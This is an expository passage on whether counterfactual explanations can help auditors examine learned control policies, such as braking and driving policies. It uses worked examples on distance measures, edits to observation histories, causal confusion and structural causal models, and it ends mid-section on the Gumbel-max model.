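# Can Counterfactual Explanations Audit Learned Control Policies?

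## Counterfactual explanations, control policies and the needs of an auditor

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by naming a small change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, the explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to argue that companies could explain automated decisions to people without revealing how the model works. Many researchers who study classifiers, models that sort an input into one of several categories, adopted the idea.

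Control is a harder setting because a system that drives a car, moves bicycles between docking stations or runs the cooling of a data centre makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Many such systems use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, from searches that stopped at 2024. It repeats the conclusion of *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) that few people have tried counterfactual explanations on these systems.

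It also matters who wants the explanation. Wachter and her co-authors, who were concerned with data protection, had in mind a loan applicant who wants to understand a refusal, contest it, or do better next time. An auditor, such as a regulator or an accident investigator, comes from outside the company and has to find out whether an account of the system's conduct is correct, including the company's own account. It is an open question whether counterfactual explanations can help with this when the system is a learned one that acts step by step. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding exactly what to change and what to observe afterwards.

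### Policies, histories and loops

A policy is the learned function that maps what a system observes to its next action or planned path. Some policies give a single action for each observation, while others give a probability for every available action, and the system samples an action from those probabilities. In the highway simulator released in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), the observation is a grid of 25 numbers, five each for the policy's own car and the four closest vehicles ahead: whether the vehicle is there, its position along two axes and its velocity along the same two. The policy turns those numbers into probabilities for five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A planner is a driving policy that outputs a short future path for the car.

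An observation usually captures only part of the situation. For example, a camera image does not show a child behind a parked van. Many policies therefore use an observation history, which includes past frames, speeds and actions along with the present observation, so that they can still take into account a child who was visible a second ago. Anyone who changes the present observation in such a policy's input must also decide how much of the past to change.

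In an open-loop test, a policy receives recorded inputs, so its actions do not affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the next observation, as in real driving. A rollout is one closed-loop run from a given start. The two tests can give very different results in practice. Suppose a policy steers two centimetres too far to the left at every step. In an open-loop test it looks almost perfect, because each new frame was recorded from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test the errors add up and the car leaves its lane.

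Two questions that sound alike need different evidence. Anyone can answer "Would the policy have braked if the gap had been longer?" by running the policy once on the altered input. The answer to "Would the cars have collided if the policy had not braked?" depends on the other driver, the road surface and everything else that happens in the following seconds, so running the policy on one more input does not settle it.

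### The smallest change that alters a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned the idea into an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, f the trained model, y′ the output one asks about and x′ the changed input. Keeping the model fixed, one looks for

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output on the changed input is from the target, and d measures how far the changed input is from the original. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two. In practice, one solves for x′ with a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. The search can stop at a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested presenting the other solutions as well, as a set of diverse explanations. To apply the method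 to a policy, one can let f be the probability of braking, for example, and y′ a low value of it.

A counterfactual found by this search is valid if it changes the policy's decision. The objective favours valid results but does not guarantee them, since the search may stop before reaching the target. A single query to the policy is enough to check. For a policy, we also have to define what counts as a decision. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a user of a self-driving car will rarely care why the steering angle changed by a fraction of a degree, but may well care why the car chose one route over another.

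The objective has no term for plausibility, which is whether the changed input could occur in the world. Wachter and colleagues recognized this danger for images, where the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, pixel changes that people barely see but that flip the model's answer. They thought it was at least as important for a changed input to be possible as for it to be close, and that more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images. Their warning applies to driving policies that work from cameras.

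Researchers also have not settled what "realistic" should mean for policies. With a classifier, they can compare an altered input with the training data. Gajcin and Dusparic note that reinforcement learning has no ready equivalent, because the system generates its own experience, and that even for classifiers different authors measure realism in different ways. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) wrote the standard by hand. They trained a policy to move bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme and generated counterfactuals for 100 of its decisions. They counted a result as plausible if it met three rules, among them that no station holds more bicycles than it has room for. These rules set a low bar, but a neural network that had learned from recorded data to produce altered states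 met them only 82% of the time, and its other explanations described stations that could not exist. Methods that reached their altered states by running the simulator always met the rules.

An implausible counterfactual can be true of the policy but describe a situation that may never occur. Rachum and colleagues note that after long training a policy may behave arbitrarily on observations it never visits, since nothing in training has corrected it there. An edit that produces such an observation flips the decision for reasons that have little to do with how the policy behaves on the road.

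Finally, sparsity means that the edit changes few features. People find "the gap was too short" easier to use than a list of forty small adjustments. Whether an explanation is sparse depends on the distance measure. Squared differences favour many small changes across all the features, while absolute differences tend to leave most features unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommended absolute differences, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). With this scaling, a change of a given size adds less to the distance when the feature varies a lot in the data than when it hardly varies.

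### How the choice of distance picks the reason

An invented case shows how much hangs on that recommendation. A car follows another and brakes whenever

gap − 4 × closing speed − 15

is below zero, with the gap in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s the score is 30 − 20 − 15 = −5, so the car brakes. Why did it brake? The decision reaches its boundary with 5 m more gap, or with 1.25 m/s less closing speed. Both edits are valid. Which of them is the smaller depends on the ruler.

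| Edit | Metres and m/s | Kilometres and m/s | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 5 m longer | 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Closing speed 1.25 m/s lower | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In raw numbers the speed edit is smaller, so the explanation is that the car was closing too fast. But recording the gap in kilometres makes the gap edit smaller, so raw numbers are an unreliable way to compare the edits. The last column divides each edit by the standard deviation of that quantity in the reference data, assuming 10 m for gaps and 1 m/s for closing speeds. On this scale the gap edit is smaller, and the explanation is that the other car was too near.

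Scaling removes the arbitrariness of units but makes the result depend on a data set. For this rule, the gap edit is smaller whenever the standard deviation of the gap, in metres, is more than four times that of the closing speed, in metres per second. If the reference data come from slow city queues, where the standard deviation of the gap might be only 3 m, the gap edit measures 1.67 and the closing-speed edit 1.25. The closing speed is then the reason again, even though the car and its braking rule have not changed.

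Using squared distance changes the answer again, because the nearest point on the boundary then differs in both gap and closing speed. When distance is measured in raw units, that point has 0.29 m more gap and 1.18 m/s less closing speed. When it is measured in standard deviations, the point has 4.31 m more gap and 0.17 m/s less closing speed. Neither explanation is sparse, and the first heavily favours closing speed as the reason, while the second heavily favours the gap.

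Wachter and colleagues found the same thing in a trained model. Their small network, with 941 weights, predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT score and race. For each student, they looked for the changes to these inputs that would have brought the prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39.0. Unscaled squared distance gave a counterfactual of 1.5 and 38.4, which changed mainly the grade average. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation gave 3.0 and 34.0, and their recommended measure gave 3.1 and 34.0, which changed only the LSAT score. For another student, unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6.

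One result, though, was the same under all three measures. The data coded two of the five students shown as black, and when the researchers allowed only the two real codes for race, all three measures changed those students' race to white. The model's dependence on race was therefore not a result of which measure they chose. The boundary of the braking rule also stays the same whichever measure is used. The car needs a gap of 15 m plus 4 m for every metre per second of closing speed. An auditor can rely more on findings that hold under several reasonable measures than on a single "smallest" edit, and can learn more from the full trade-off between gap and speed than from either edit.

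### Four things that go by the name

In work on control policies, "counterfactual" refers to at least four operations: changing the input, the sequence of actions, the environment or the policy itself.

Changing the input alters only what the policy observes, and the result is what the policy would then have done. The Wachter objective describes this operation, which is the subject here because it yields the most direct claim about why a policy acted and because an outsider who can run the policy can test that claim.

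When a counterfactual explanation changes a sequence of actions, the policy's later inputs depend on how the system responds. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that turned left, where the explanation might be that going straight would have taken it into a hole. Their software also searches for different past actions that would have led to a state in which the policy would now choose differently. Such explanations depend on how the world behaves as much as on the policy, so they require a simulator or a causal model.

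A changed environment alters an event or a rule outside the system. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an autonomous car that takes a long detour and explains that it would have used the shorter road if that road had not been blocked. Removing the obstruction from what the policy observes shows which route it picks, but this changes only the input. An open road would also carry different traffic, which the car would go on to meet. They also propose varying the system's goal, its preference among objectives and the social expectations that apply to it. If the policy receives its goal as an input, as a robotaxi might receive a destination, changing the goal is a changed input too. If training has built the preference into the weights, varying it requires a different policy.

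A method called COUNTERPOL does exactly that. Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, designed it to find the least change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level, better or worse. As Rachum and colleagues describe it, the method minimises

|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here π₀ is the original policy, π the altered one, J(π) the average total reward that π earns, and R the target. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities of the two policies differ, and k sets the weight of that difference. The objective has the same form as the Wachter objective, with a policy in place of the input. The result is a second policy, and comparing it with the original, observation by observation, provides the explanation. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing total reward with a measure of a particular behaviour.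 In their hypothetical example, to cut a collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1, the policy must move probability from speeding up to slowing down when a vehicle is close ahead, but can stay almost the same elsewhere. They did not implement this adaptation.

Rachum and colleagues also list its weaknesses. Several altered policies may be equally close to the original, different starting points may lead to different ones, and k needs tuning for every new task. In the original method, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the divergence term could keep the policy so close to its starting point that it never reached the target, so they reset the reference policy at regular intervals during the search. Each stage then stays close to the one before, but the objective no longer limits the total distance from the original policy, so "least change" describes the result only loosely. When the target is the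 highest possible reward, the objective reduces to that of a standard training algorithm, and the explanation amounts to further training.

A counterfactual that changes the policy may be just what a developer wants. But an auditor who asks why a car braked last Tuesday needs to know what the policy then in the car responded to, and a policy that never drove the car can help only indirectly, by indicating what a repair would alter. Auditors have a stronger reason to consider changed actions and changed environments. An inquiry seldom stops at what the policy would have done, and to determine whether someone would have been hurt, the auditor has to combine a changed input with a changed action or a changed environment.

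### What an auditor has to ask

A counterfactual explanation of a control policy can fail an auditor in five ways. It can be false of the policy, leave out too much, fail to predict nearby behaviour, have no bearing on the outcome, or be impossible for an outsider to check. An explanation that avoids one of these failures may still have any of the others.

The truth of an explanation is the easiest to establish. If the gap in the braking example is set to 35 m and the closing speed stays at 5 m/s, the score is zero and the car does not brake, as the explanation claimed. But this claim is only about the policy. Wachter and colleagues were explicit that such statements describe what a model's output depends on and need not reflect facts about the world. If a policy braked because of a shadow, the counterfactual "without the shadow it would have driven on" would still be true.

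A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead an auditor because it is incomplete. Wachter and colleagues reasoned that if the smallest edit that flips a decision changes a person's race, then the treatment of that person depends on race. If the edit leaves race alone, the decision may still depend on it, because a single counterfactual reveals only some of the things on which the decision depends. An auditor of vehicles therefore can't conclude that a policy ignores a feature just because the explanation omits it. Suppose a policy has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the right action in training without being a reason for it, such as the glow of brake lights in the next lane. If the smallest edit that flips the decision is to the gap between vehicles, the brake lights will not appear in the explanation. How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose.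 A driver who wants to know why the car slowed may be content with one factor, but someone looking for a hidden dependence has to vary the suspected factor deliberately.

An explanation should also help a reader predict what the policy will do in similar situations. A reader told that "it would not have braked at 35 m" may conclude that 35 m is a safe threshold, but at a closing speed of 6 m/s the car needs 39 m, so it brakes at 35 m. Rachum and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation of one episode may fit that episode's incidental details too closely. They are concerned with patterns, such as a fleet of robotaxis that brakes harder than it should near cyclists, or a music service that answers one request in ten with the same song. No single play of the song needs explaining, because the fault is visible only in how often it plays. Wachter and colleagues had similarly judged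 that large-scale statistics uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. Both arguments favour generating counterfactuals for many situations and examining their distribution, which takes more work than explaining one event.

An explanation can be true, fairly complete and predictive, and still concern a decision that did not affect the outcome. With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the cars would collide in six seconds if neither changed speed. The rule shows where braking begins, but not whether braking at that moment prevented a crash, made no difference, or caused the vehicle behind to run into the car.

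To repeat the test on the braking decision, an outsider needs access to the recorded input, the same version of the policy and a way to run it. Query access, the ability to run a policy on chosen inputs and see its outputs, is enough to confirm that a given edit is valid. Confirming that no smaller edit exists takes far more work, because it requires searching the space of inputs. Some search methods need white-box access, which includes the model's weights, gradients or internal signals. Gajcin and Dusparic place an early method for Atari games in this group and contrast it with a later one that doesn't use the policy's internals. The simulator-based methods for the bicycle scheme instead require a simulator that can be set to any chosen intermediate state.

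The outsider also needs to know the distance measure and the data behind it. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that a single decision usually has many suitable counterfactuals, so whoever produces the explanation can choose among them. After a disputed braking incident, the car's owner could report that the vehicle ahead was 5 m too near, and a critic that the car was closing 1.25 m/s too fast. Both would be right about the policy, and only someone who knew which distance measure each had used could see why they disagreed.

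## Theory: changing the input of a policy that has memory and acts repeatedly

The best argument for explaining a policy by changing its input is that anyone who can run the policy can check the explanation. Many other kinds of explanation cannot be checked this way. Feature attribution, for example, scores each input by its share in the decision, but no single run of the policy can show that a score of 0.3 should have been 0.2.

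### Checking an explanation by running the policy

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a method built around this check. It is meant for systems in which a language model uses several explanation tools to answer a user's questions about a policy. The language model in such a system can turn unreliable tool output into confident prose, so FAX has it split its draft answer into claims and test the doubtful ones on the policy. One tool edits the policy's input and reports the action the policy then takes. Another searches for counterfactuals and accepts an edit only if running the policy on the edited input produces a different decision. If the draft claims that a policy made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the language model can remove iron from the input and see whether the policy still makes the pickaxe. It then drops or rewrites the claims that failed,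 and omits or hedges those it could not settle.

The tests of FAX used three policies for a survival game called Crafter, each trained for a different aim, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights. For each of 41 questions about these policies, a second language model read the explanation and derived five predictions of the form "after this edit, the policy will take that action", which were then checked by running the policy. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the strongest alternative and 17% for FAX without its testing step. Having the language model reconsider its draft without running the policy gave 18%, so rewriting alone does not explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from the extra information FAX gets by querying the policy, since no comparison system made the same number of queries without aiming them at particular claims. Nearly all the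 answers written by language models scored close to the maximum for fluency, so a reader could not have identified the accurate ones by their style.

More than half of the predictions still failed. Some of those failures come from the second language model, which can misread an explanation or propose a muddled edit. A verified claim can also fail to hold in a new situation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a verified counterfactual doesn't prove a unique cause or a rule that holds elsewhere.

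The braking rule from the previous section shows why. Under that rule, the car brakes when gap − 4 × closing speed − 15 is below zero, so at a closing speed of 5 m/s it brakes at a gap of 30 m but not at 35 m. A cruder policy that brakes at any gap under 35 m, whatever the speed, gives the same two results. But at a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the original policy drives on and the cruder one brakes. An auditor needs queries at several speeds to tell them apart.

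Testing one feature at a time can also miss a feature that matters. For example, a policy might brake if the rule's score is negative or if the car ahead has its brake lights on. When both are true, it still brakes if only the lights are switched off or only the gap is lengthened. FAX counts a claim as refuted when removing the feature it names leaves the action unchanged, so it would reject both "it braked because of the lights" and "it braked because of the gap". Only editing both features together shows what the policy depends on. The number of joint edits grows quickly, and the 104 editable features of the Crafter policies already make 5,356 pairs.

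### Editing what a policy remembers

The Crafter policies choose each action from a description of the present situation, so an edit to the present is all that a test requires. A driving policy often needs the past as well. Suppose another car cuts in ahead, and the policy has no sensor for closing speed. It observes a gap of 30.5 m, then 0.1 s later a gap of 30.0 m, and infers that the gap is closing at 5 m/s. The braking rule, written in terms of the two gaps, becomes

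gap now − 40 × (earlier gap − gap now) − 15

The score is −5, as before, and the car brakes. Several edits bring the score to zero:

| Edit | Earlier gap | Gap now | Inferred closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 m | 30.0 m | 5 m/s |
| Latest frame only | 30.5 m | 30.12 m | 3.78 m/s |
| Earlier frame only | 30.375 m | 30.0 m | 3.75 m/s |
| Both frames by the same amount | 35.5 m | 35.0 m | 5 m/s |

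A search for the smallest change edits the distance in the latest frame, because each metre added there raises the score by 41. Adding 12 cm to that frame alone stops the car from braking by lowering the inferred speed. With 12 cm more room in both frames, the score is −4.88 and the car still brakes, so an auditor might wrongly conclude from the edit that the car would not have braked with 12 cm more room.

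A car closing steadily at 3.78 m/s would produce the edited pair of gaps, but the pair conflicts with the recorded drive, in which the gap was closing at 5 m/s at the earlier frame. Slowing from 5 to 3.78 m/s within a tenth of a second requires a relative deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than the acceleration due to gravity. The edit therefore makes sense only in a different drive, in which the cars had been closing more slowly all along.

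The edit's size also depends on the frame rate. If the frames are 0.05 s apart, a 6 cm change in the latest frame is enough to flip the decision, though the policy brakes in the same situations as before. An edit that small may be within the sensor's measurement error.

Moving both frames by 5 m keeps the closing speed at 5 m/s and gives the same answer as for the policy without memory. But under the usual distance measures this is a far larger change than 12 cm, so a search will not find it unless it is constrained to keep the two frames consistent with each other.

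### What research on time series has solved

Researchers who work on classifiers for time series, such as heart traces and machine sensor readings, have the same problem. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) survey their methods in *What-If Explanations Over Time* and note that a change at one moment may require matching changes at others to keep the series realistic. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026), which deals with forecasts, attributes implausible counterfactuals to treating each time step as a separate feature, as the 12 cm edit does.

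One remedy in the survey, Native Guide, finds the most similar recorded series with a different label and copies a segment of it into the original. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) instead changes the series directly, but rewards changes that bring it closer to real examples of the target class. It measures closeness with soft-DTW, which allows one series to stretch in time to match another.

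*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to reduce each series to between 8 and 64 numbers. A second network changes these numbers, and the autoencoder converts them back into a full series, so each change affects the whole series. On 13 data sets, an average of 95% of the counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision. They were also close to the training data, according to three outlier detectors. The total change was larger than with methods that edit time steps directly. Similarly, the consistent edit to the braking policy requires a change of 5 m, compared with 12 cm for the inconsistent one.

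These methods do much to keep an edited series coherent, and an auditor could use them to rule out edits like the 12 cm one. They do less to ensure that a driving history is physically possible. Li and colleagues tested series with a single variable, whereas a car's history combines gaps, speeds and pedal positions that must be consistent with one another. An outlier detector can check whether a series resembles recorded ones, but not whether a car could have produced it. A heart-trace classifier does not influence the next heartbeat, but a driving policy's history contains the results of its own earlier actions. Anyone who edits ten seconds of that history must therefore check whether the policy would still have taken those actions.

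### Searching in a simpler description of the scene

In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) studied policies that drive a simulated car on a highway or into a roundabout. Each policy's input is a stack of the last four bird's-eye images of the traffic, which contains 128 × 64 × 4, or almost 33,000, values. A useful counterfactual has to supply four images in which every vehicle moves as a real one could, but searching through pixel values tends to produce adversarial perturbations instead.

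The researchers therefore searched for counterfactuals in a much shorter description of the scene. They used policy distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate the choices of the original policy, the "teacher". The driving students receive 24 numbers, including the vehicles' positions and velocities. The researchers then ran Wachter and colleagues' search on the student. To make one policy move left instead of speeding up, for instance, the search moved the vehicle ahead closer. Finally, the researchers redrew the edited scene as images and ran the teacher on them. They counted a counterfactual as valid only if the teacher changed its decision to the action the student chose.

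The main benefit is that a velocity replaces several frames of history. In the braking example, a position of 35 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s convert back to gaps of 35.5 m and 35.0 m, which is the consistent edit. The edits are also easier to read. On the highway they altered less than 2% of the pixels, whereas two earlier methods that generate whole images altered 59% to 99% and sometimes drew vehicles off the road.

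Samadi and colleagues go further and say that their method guarantees plausibility. This claim is too strong, because their objective penalises distance from the original scene but does not stop two vehicles from overlapping. Position and velocity also do not fully determine a vehicle's past motion. A car that has held a steady speed can have the same position and velocity as one that has just braked hard, and the paper does not describe how the researchers drew the three earlier images.

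The method also runs its search on a copy of the policy, and a copy can drive well without deciding in the same way as the original. The table compares the students' rewards with the validity of the counterfactuals for three training algorithms. The reward figures are ranges because the researchers trained each student in three ways.

| Algorithm | Highway: student's reward as share of teacher's | Highway: valid | Roundabout: student's reward as share of teacher's | Roundabout: valid |
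|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 96–97% | 97% | 97–99% | 68% |
| DQN | 92–94% | 87% | 89–94% | 61% |
| PPO | 99–102% | 97% | 83–95% | 87% |

In the roundabout, the A2C student earned almost the same reward as its teacher, but nearly a third of its counterfactuals failed. The PPO student's reward was further from its teacher's, yet more of its counterfactuals were valid. This is probably because reward reflects ordinary driving, while a counterfactual lies at the boundary between decisions, where a small error in the student matters most. A counterfactual can also fail because the search stops too early. When the researchers gave less weight to changing the decision, validity for PPO on the highway fell from 97% to 22%.

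The final check on the teacher, the policy that drives the car, removes false explanations, which in the worst case are 39% of the candidates. The remaining explanations cover only decisions where the student and teacher agree, and these may not be the decisions an auditor most needs to understand. The smallest edit for the student also may not be the smallest for the teacher. The method requires an environment that provides both images and a list of objects, as a simulator does.

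Samadi and colleagues also used counterfactuals to look for general rules. They collected many counterfactuals for one policy, converted the distances and speeds into times to collision, and fitted a decision tree to get if-then rules for changing lanes. Such rules are closer to what an auditor wants than a single edit is. But they concede that the rules simplify considerably, and they do not report how often the rules agree with the policy.

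### When a policy responds to its own actions

A student that receives only positions and velocities cannot reveal that its teacher relies on something else in the picture. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a policy trained to imitate recorded human driving can come to rely on the wrong thing. Suppose that the camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the light is an excellent predictor of braking. A policy can learn to brake when the light is on and largely ignore pedestrians, so it drives badly even though it predicts the recorded actions well.

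A counterfactual search on such a policy might well find that it would not have braked if the dashboard light had been off. This explanation is valid, changes one feature, describes a scene that could easily occur and is correct about the policy. But braking turns the light on, so anyone who takes the explanation as a reason to brake mistakes an effect for a cause. For an auditor who knows what the light indicates, the explanation is valuable evidence that the policy relies on a shortcut.

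Suppose the braking rule subtracts another 10 from its score whenever the car braked at the previous step. At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the car starts to brake because of the other vehicle. Later, the gap is 28 m and the closing speed is only 2 m/s. The original rule gives 28 − 8 − 15 = 5, which would release the brake, but the extra term lowers the score to −5, so the car keeps braking. If an auditor asks about this later moment, a correct answer is that the car brakes because it was already braking. The explanation has to involve the other vehicle only at the step where braking starts, so the auditor's choice of frame matters. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem.

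De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the policy's input, for example as a small digit on the screen. In Pong, policies with the digit predicted held-out expert actions better than those without it, but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Policies that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though these counts varied widely. The comparison shows that adding the past positions made the driving worse, but not which part of that history was responsible.

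A policy with this fault can therefore still get a good open-loop accuracy score, or even a better one because of the fault. An auditor can look for the fault directly by changing the trace of the last action and leaving the traffic alone. The search must be free to edit such traces, and the input must allow them to be separated from everything else. De Haan and colleagues found that separation also mattered for their remedy, which tries policies that ignore different features and keeps the one that performs best. The remedy identified the true causes in two simple control tasks after tens of runs, but it did worse in one of them when the researchers mathematically mixed the features.

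The problem persists. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a widespread fault in policies that receive a history, and proposes a remedy that needs no further driving during training. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a related fault in robots that learn from images. If the cup always stands next to a bowl during training, a robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl.

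### When a changed decision lasts one step

Even when an edit is consistent and the policy is well-behaved, a counterfactual can overstate the edit's effect, because the policy soon decides again. Suppose the other car had cut in at 35.4 m, with a closing speed of 5 m/s. The score is 0.4 and the controlled car does not brake. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 34.9 m, the score is −0.1 and the car brakes. The counterfactual "with 5.4 m more room it would not have braked" passes the test, but on the road the extra room delays braking by only one step.

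An auditor probably wants to know what would have made a noticeable difference, such as delaying braking by three seconds. The gap closes by 15 m in that time and must still be 35 m at the end, so the other car would have had to cut in at 50 m. That is 20 m more than the original gap, whereas changing the single decision required only 5 m more.

The longer period can also change which feature looks responsible. At a gap of 30 m, lowering the closing speed by 1.25 m/s flips a single decision, but a three-second delay requires lowering it by 2.86 m/s. If the standard deviation in the data set is 5 m for gaps and 1 m/s for closing speeds, flipping the single decision takes a gap edit of 1.0 standard deviations or a speed edit of 1.25. The gap edit is smaller, so the explanation is that the other car was too near. The three-second delay takes a gap edit of 4.0 or a speed edit of 2.86, so the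 explanation becomes that the car was closing too fast.

This is less of a problem for a planner that outputs a path for the next three seconds, because a single output already shows braking planned for later. But the planner will replace that path at the next step, so finding out what the car does over three seconds requires running the policy in a loop, with a simulator or a model of the traffic.

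RACCER-Rewind, a method by Gajcin and colleagues, uses such runs to search for different past actions. It favors action sequences that are short, that the policy would be likely to follow, and whose results depend little on chance. The same simulation produces the past and the present, so they are consistent. In the bicycle scheme, however, each explanation took 71 seconds on average, and the final state differed from the original in 59% of its features, which makes the reason hard to identify. Saulières counts only six papers that compare what a system did with a sequence in which it acted differently.

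The result of any such run also depends on how other road users behave. The three-second calculation assumed that the car ahead holds its speed, in which case any amount of extra room only delays the braking. If that car accelerates at a constant 1 m/s² after cutting in, a gap of 35.5 m is enough that the policy never brakes, because the closing speed falls fast enough to keep the score at or above zero. Running the policy once on the edited input gives the same result in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from that test whether the extra room would have prevented the braking or only delayed it.

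## Theory: what would have happened after a different action

If a car brakes and hits someone, an auditor needs to know which input would have changed the policy's decision and whether swerving would have avoided the collision. Courts ask the second kind of question about people. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care.

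Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between asking whether braking hard will avoid an accident and asking whether it did prevent one. Repeated trials can answer the first question, which is about the general effect of an action. The second is about a single past event, and its answer depends partly on what would have happened without the hard braking. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions about single past events above those about general effects, because answering them requires stronger assumptions.

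### Infer, change, predict

Pearl's method for answering such questions starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable from its causes and a hidden random term. For example, one equation might give a car's next speed from its present speed, the pedal position and the grip of the road, where grip is the hidden term. The method has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden terms from what happened.
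2. Action: replace the action taken with the one in question.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the inferred hidden terms.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes 30 m before a stationary lorry and hits it at 10 m/s. Past tests show that the car can decelerate at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, and that the two conditions are equally common. Would the car have avoided the lorry if it had braked 5 m earlier?

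The square of the impact speed is 20² − 2 × deceleration × 30. For an impact at 10 m/s, the deceleration must have been 5 m/s², so the road was wet. On a wet road the car needs 40 m to stop, so braking 35 m away would still have led to a collision with the lorry, at about 7 m/s. Braking 45 m away would have stopped the car with 5 m to spare.

Skipping the first step gives a different answer. On a dry road the car stops in 25 m, so a car that brakes at 35 m hits the lorry half the time. That is the right forecast for the next car, but it doesn't apply to this one, because the crash shows what state the road was in.

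### Three models that fit every experiment

The lorry example has an exact answer because the hidden term can be calculated from the impact speed, and the physics gives the effect of that term on every braking point. Often neither is true. Suppose extensive tests show that, in a certain emergency, braking and swerving each lead to a collision with probability 0.4. A car braked and collided. What is the chance that swerving would also have ended in a collision?

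Let u be a hidden random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that determines the result of each action. The table shows three ways it could do so.

| What lies behind u | Braking collides if u is | Swerving collides if u is | Chance that swerving would also have collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice under the car | below 0.4 | below 0.4 | 1 |
| Unrelated hazards | below 0.4 | below 0.16, or between 0.4 and 0.64 | 0.4 |
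| A pedestrian who freezes or runs | below 0.4 | above 0.6 | 0 |

If there is ice under the car, both braking and swerving fail. If braking might fail because of worn brake pads and swerving because of a car in the next lane, knowing that one fails doesn't help predict whether the other does. In a third case, the pedestrian freezes in the lane 40% of the time, runs to the side 40% of the time and otherwise steps back. The car hits them when braking only if they freeze, and when swerving only if they run, so at least one of the two manoeuvres avoids them.

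In all three models, each action leads to a collision 40% of the time. An experimenter could stage the emergency thousands of times, choosing the action at random, and still be unable to tell the models apart, because the car can't both brake and swerve on the same occasion. The answer is therefore not identifiable, meaning that models which fit all the available data give different answers. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves the same point for continuous outcomes, such as the position of an object that a robot pushes. The proof uses two models in which a random term U gives the result of one action. The result of the other action is U in one model and −U in the other. When U follows a bell curve centred on zero, U and −U have the same distribution, so no experiment can separate the models.

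The ambiguity affects individual events but not averages. If the car brakes in 1,000 such emergencies, about 400 end in collisions, and swerving every time would also have produced about 400. With ice, swerving would have led to collisions in the same emergencies as braking. With the pedestrian, swerving would have prevented all of the actual collisions and caused about 400 in other emergencies. A regulator choosing between two policies for a fleet may need only the averages, but an investigator explaining one crash needs to know which model is right.

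Even the averages can be wrong if they come from ordinary driving instead of experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented clinic where doctors give one treatment only to the oldest patients. With one choice of numbers, that treatment would cure 40% of all patients and the alternative 30%. But in the clinic's records none of the patients on the better treatment recover, compared with 37.5% of the others, because the oldest patients are also the hardest to cure. Driving records have the same problem if drivers swerve only when they can see that the next lane is clear. Yang and colleagues show that records give the correct averages if they contain everything that influenced the choice of action and if each action was sometimes taken in the given situation. An auditor with a policy's full input can meet the first condition, but not the second if the policy always brakes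 in that situation, because its records then contain no swerves.

The auditor can resolve the ambiguity by learning more about the hidden term. If a camera recorded the pedestrian standing still, the auditor can rule out ice and conclude that swerving would have worked. How much the auditor can learn depends on what the vehicle recorded.

### An assumption that selects one answer

When the hidden term stays hidden, researchers usually choose a causal model by assumption. Oberst and Sontag introduced one that many later studies use, the Gumbel-max model. It gives every possible outcome j a score,

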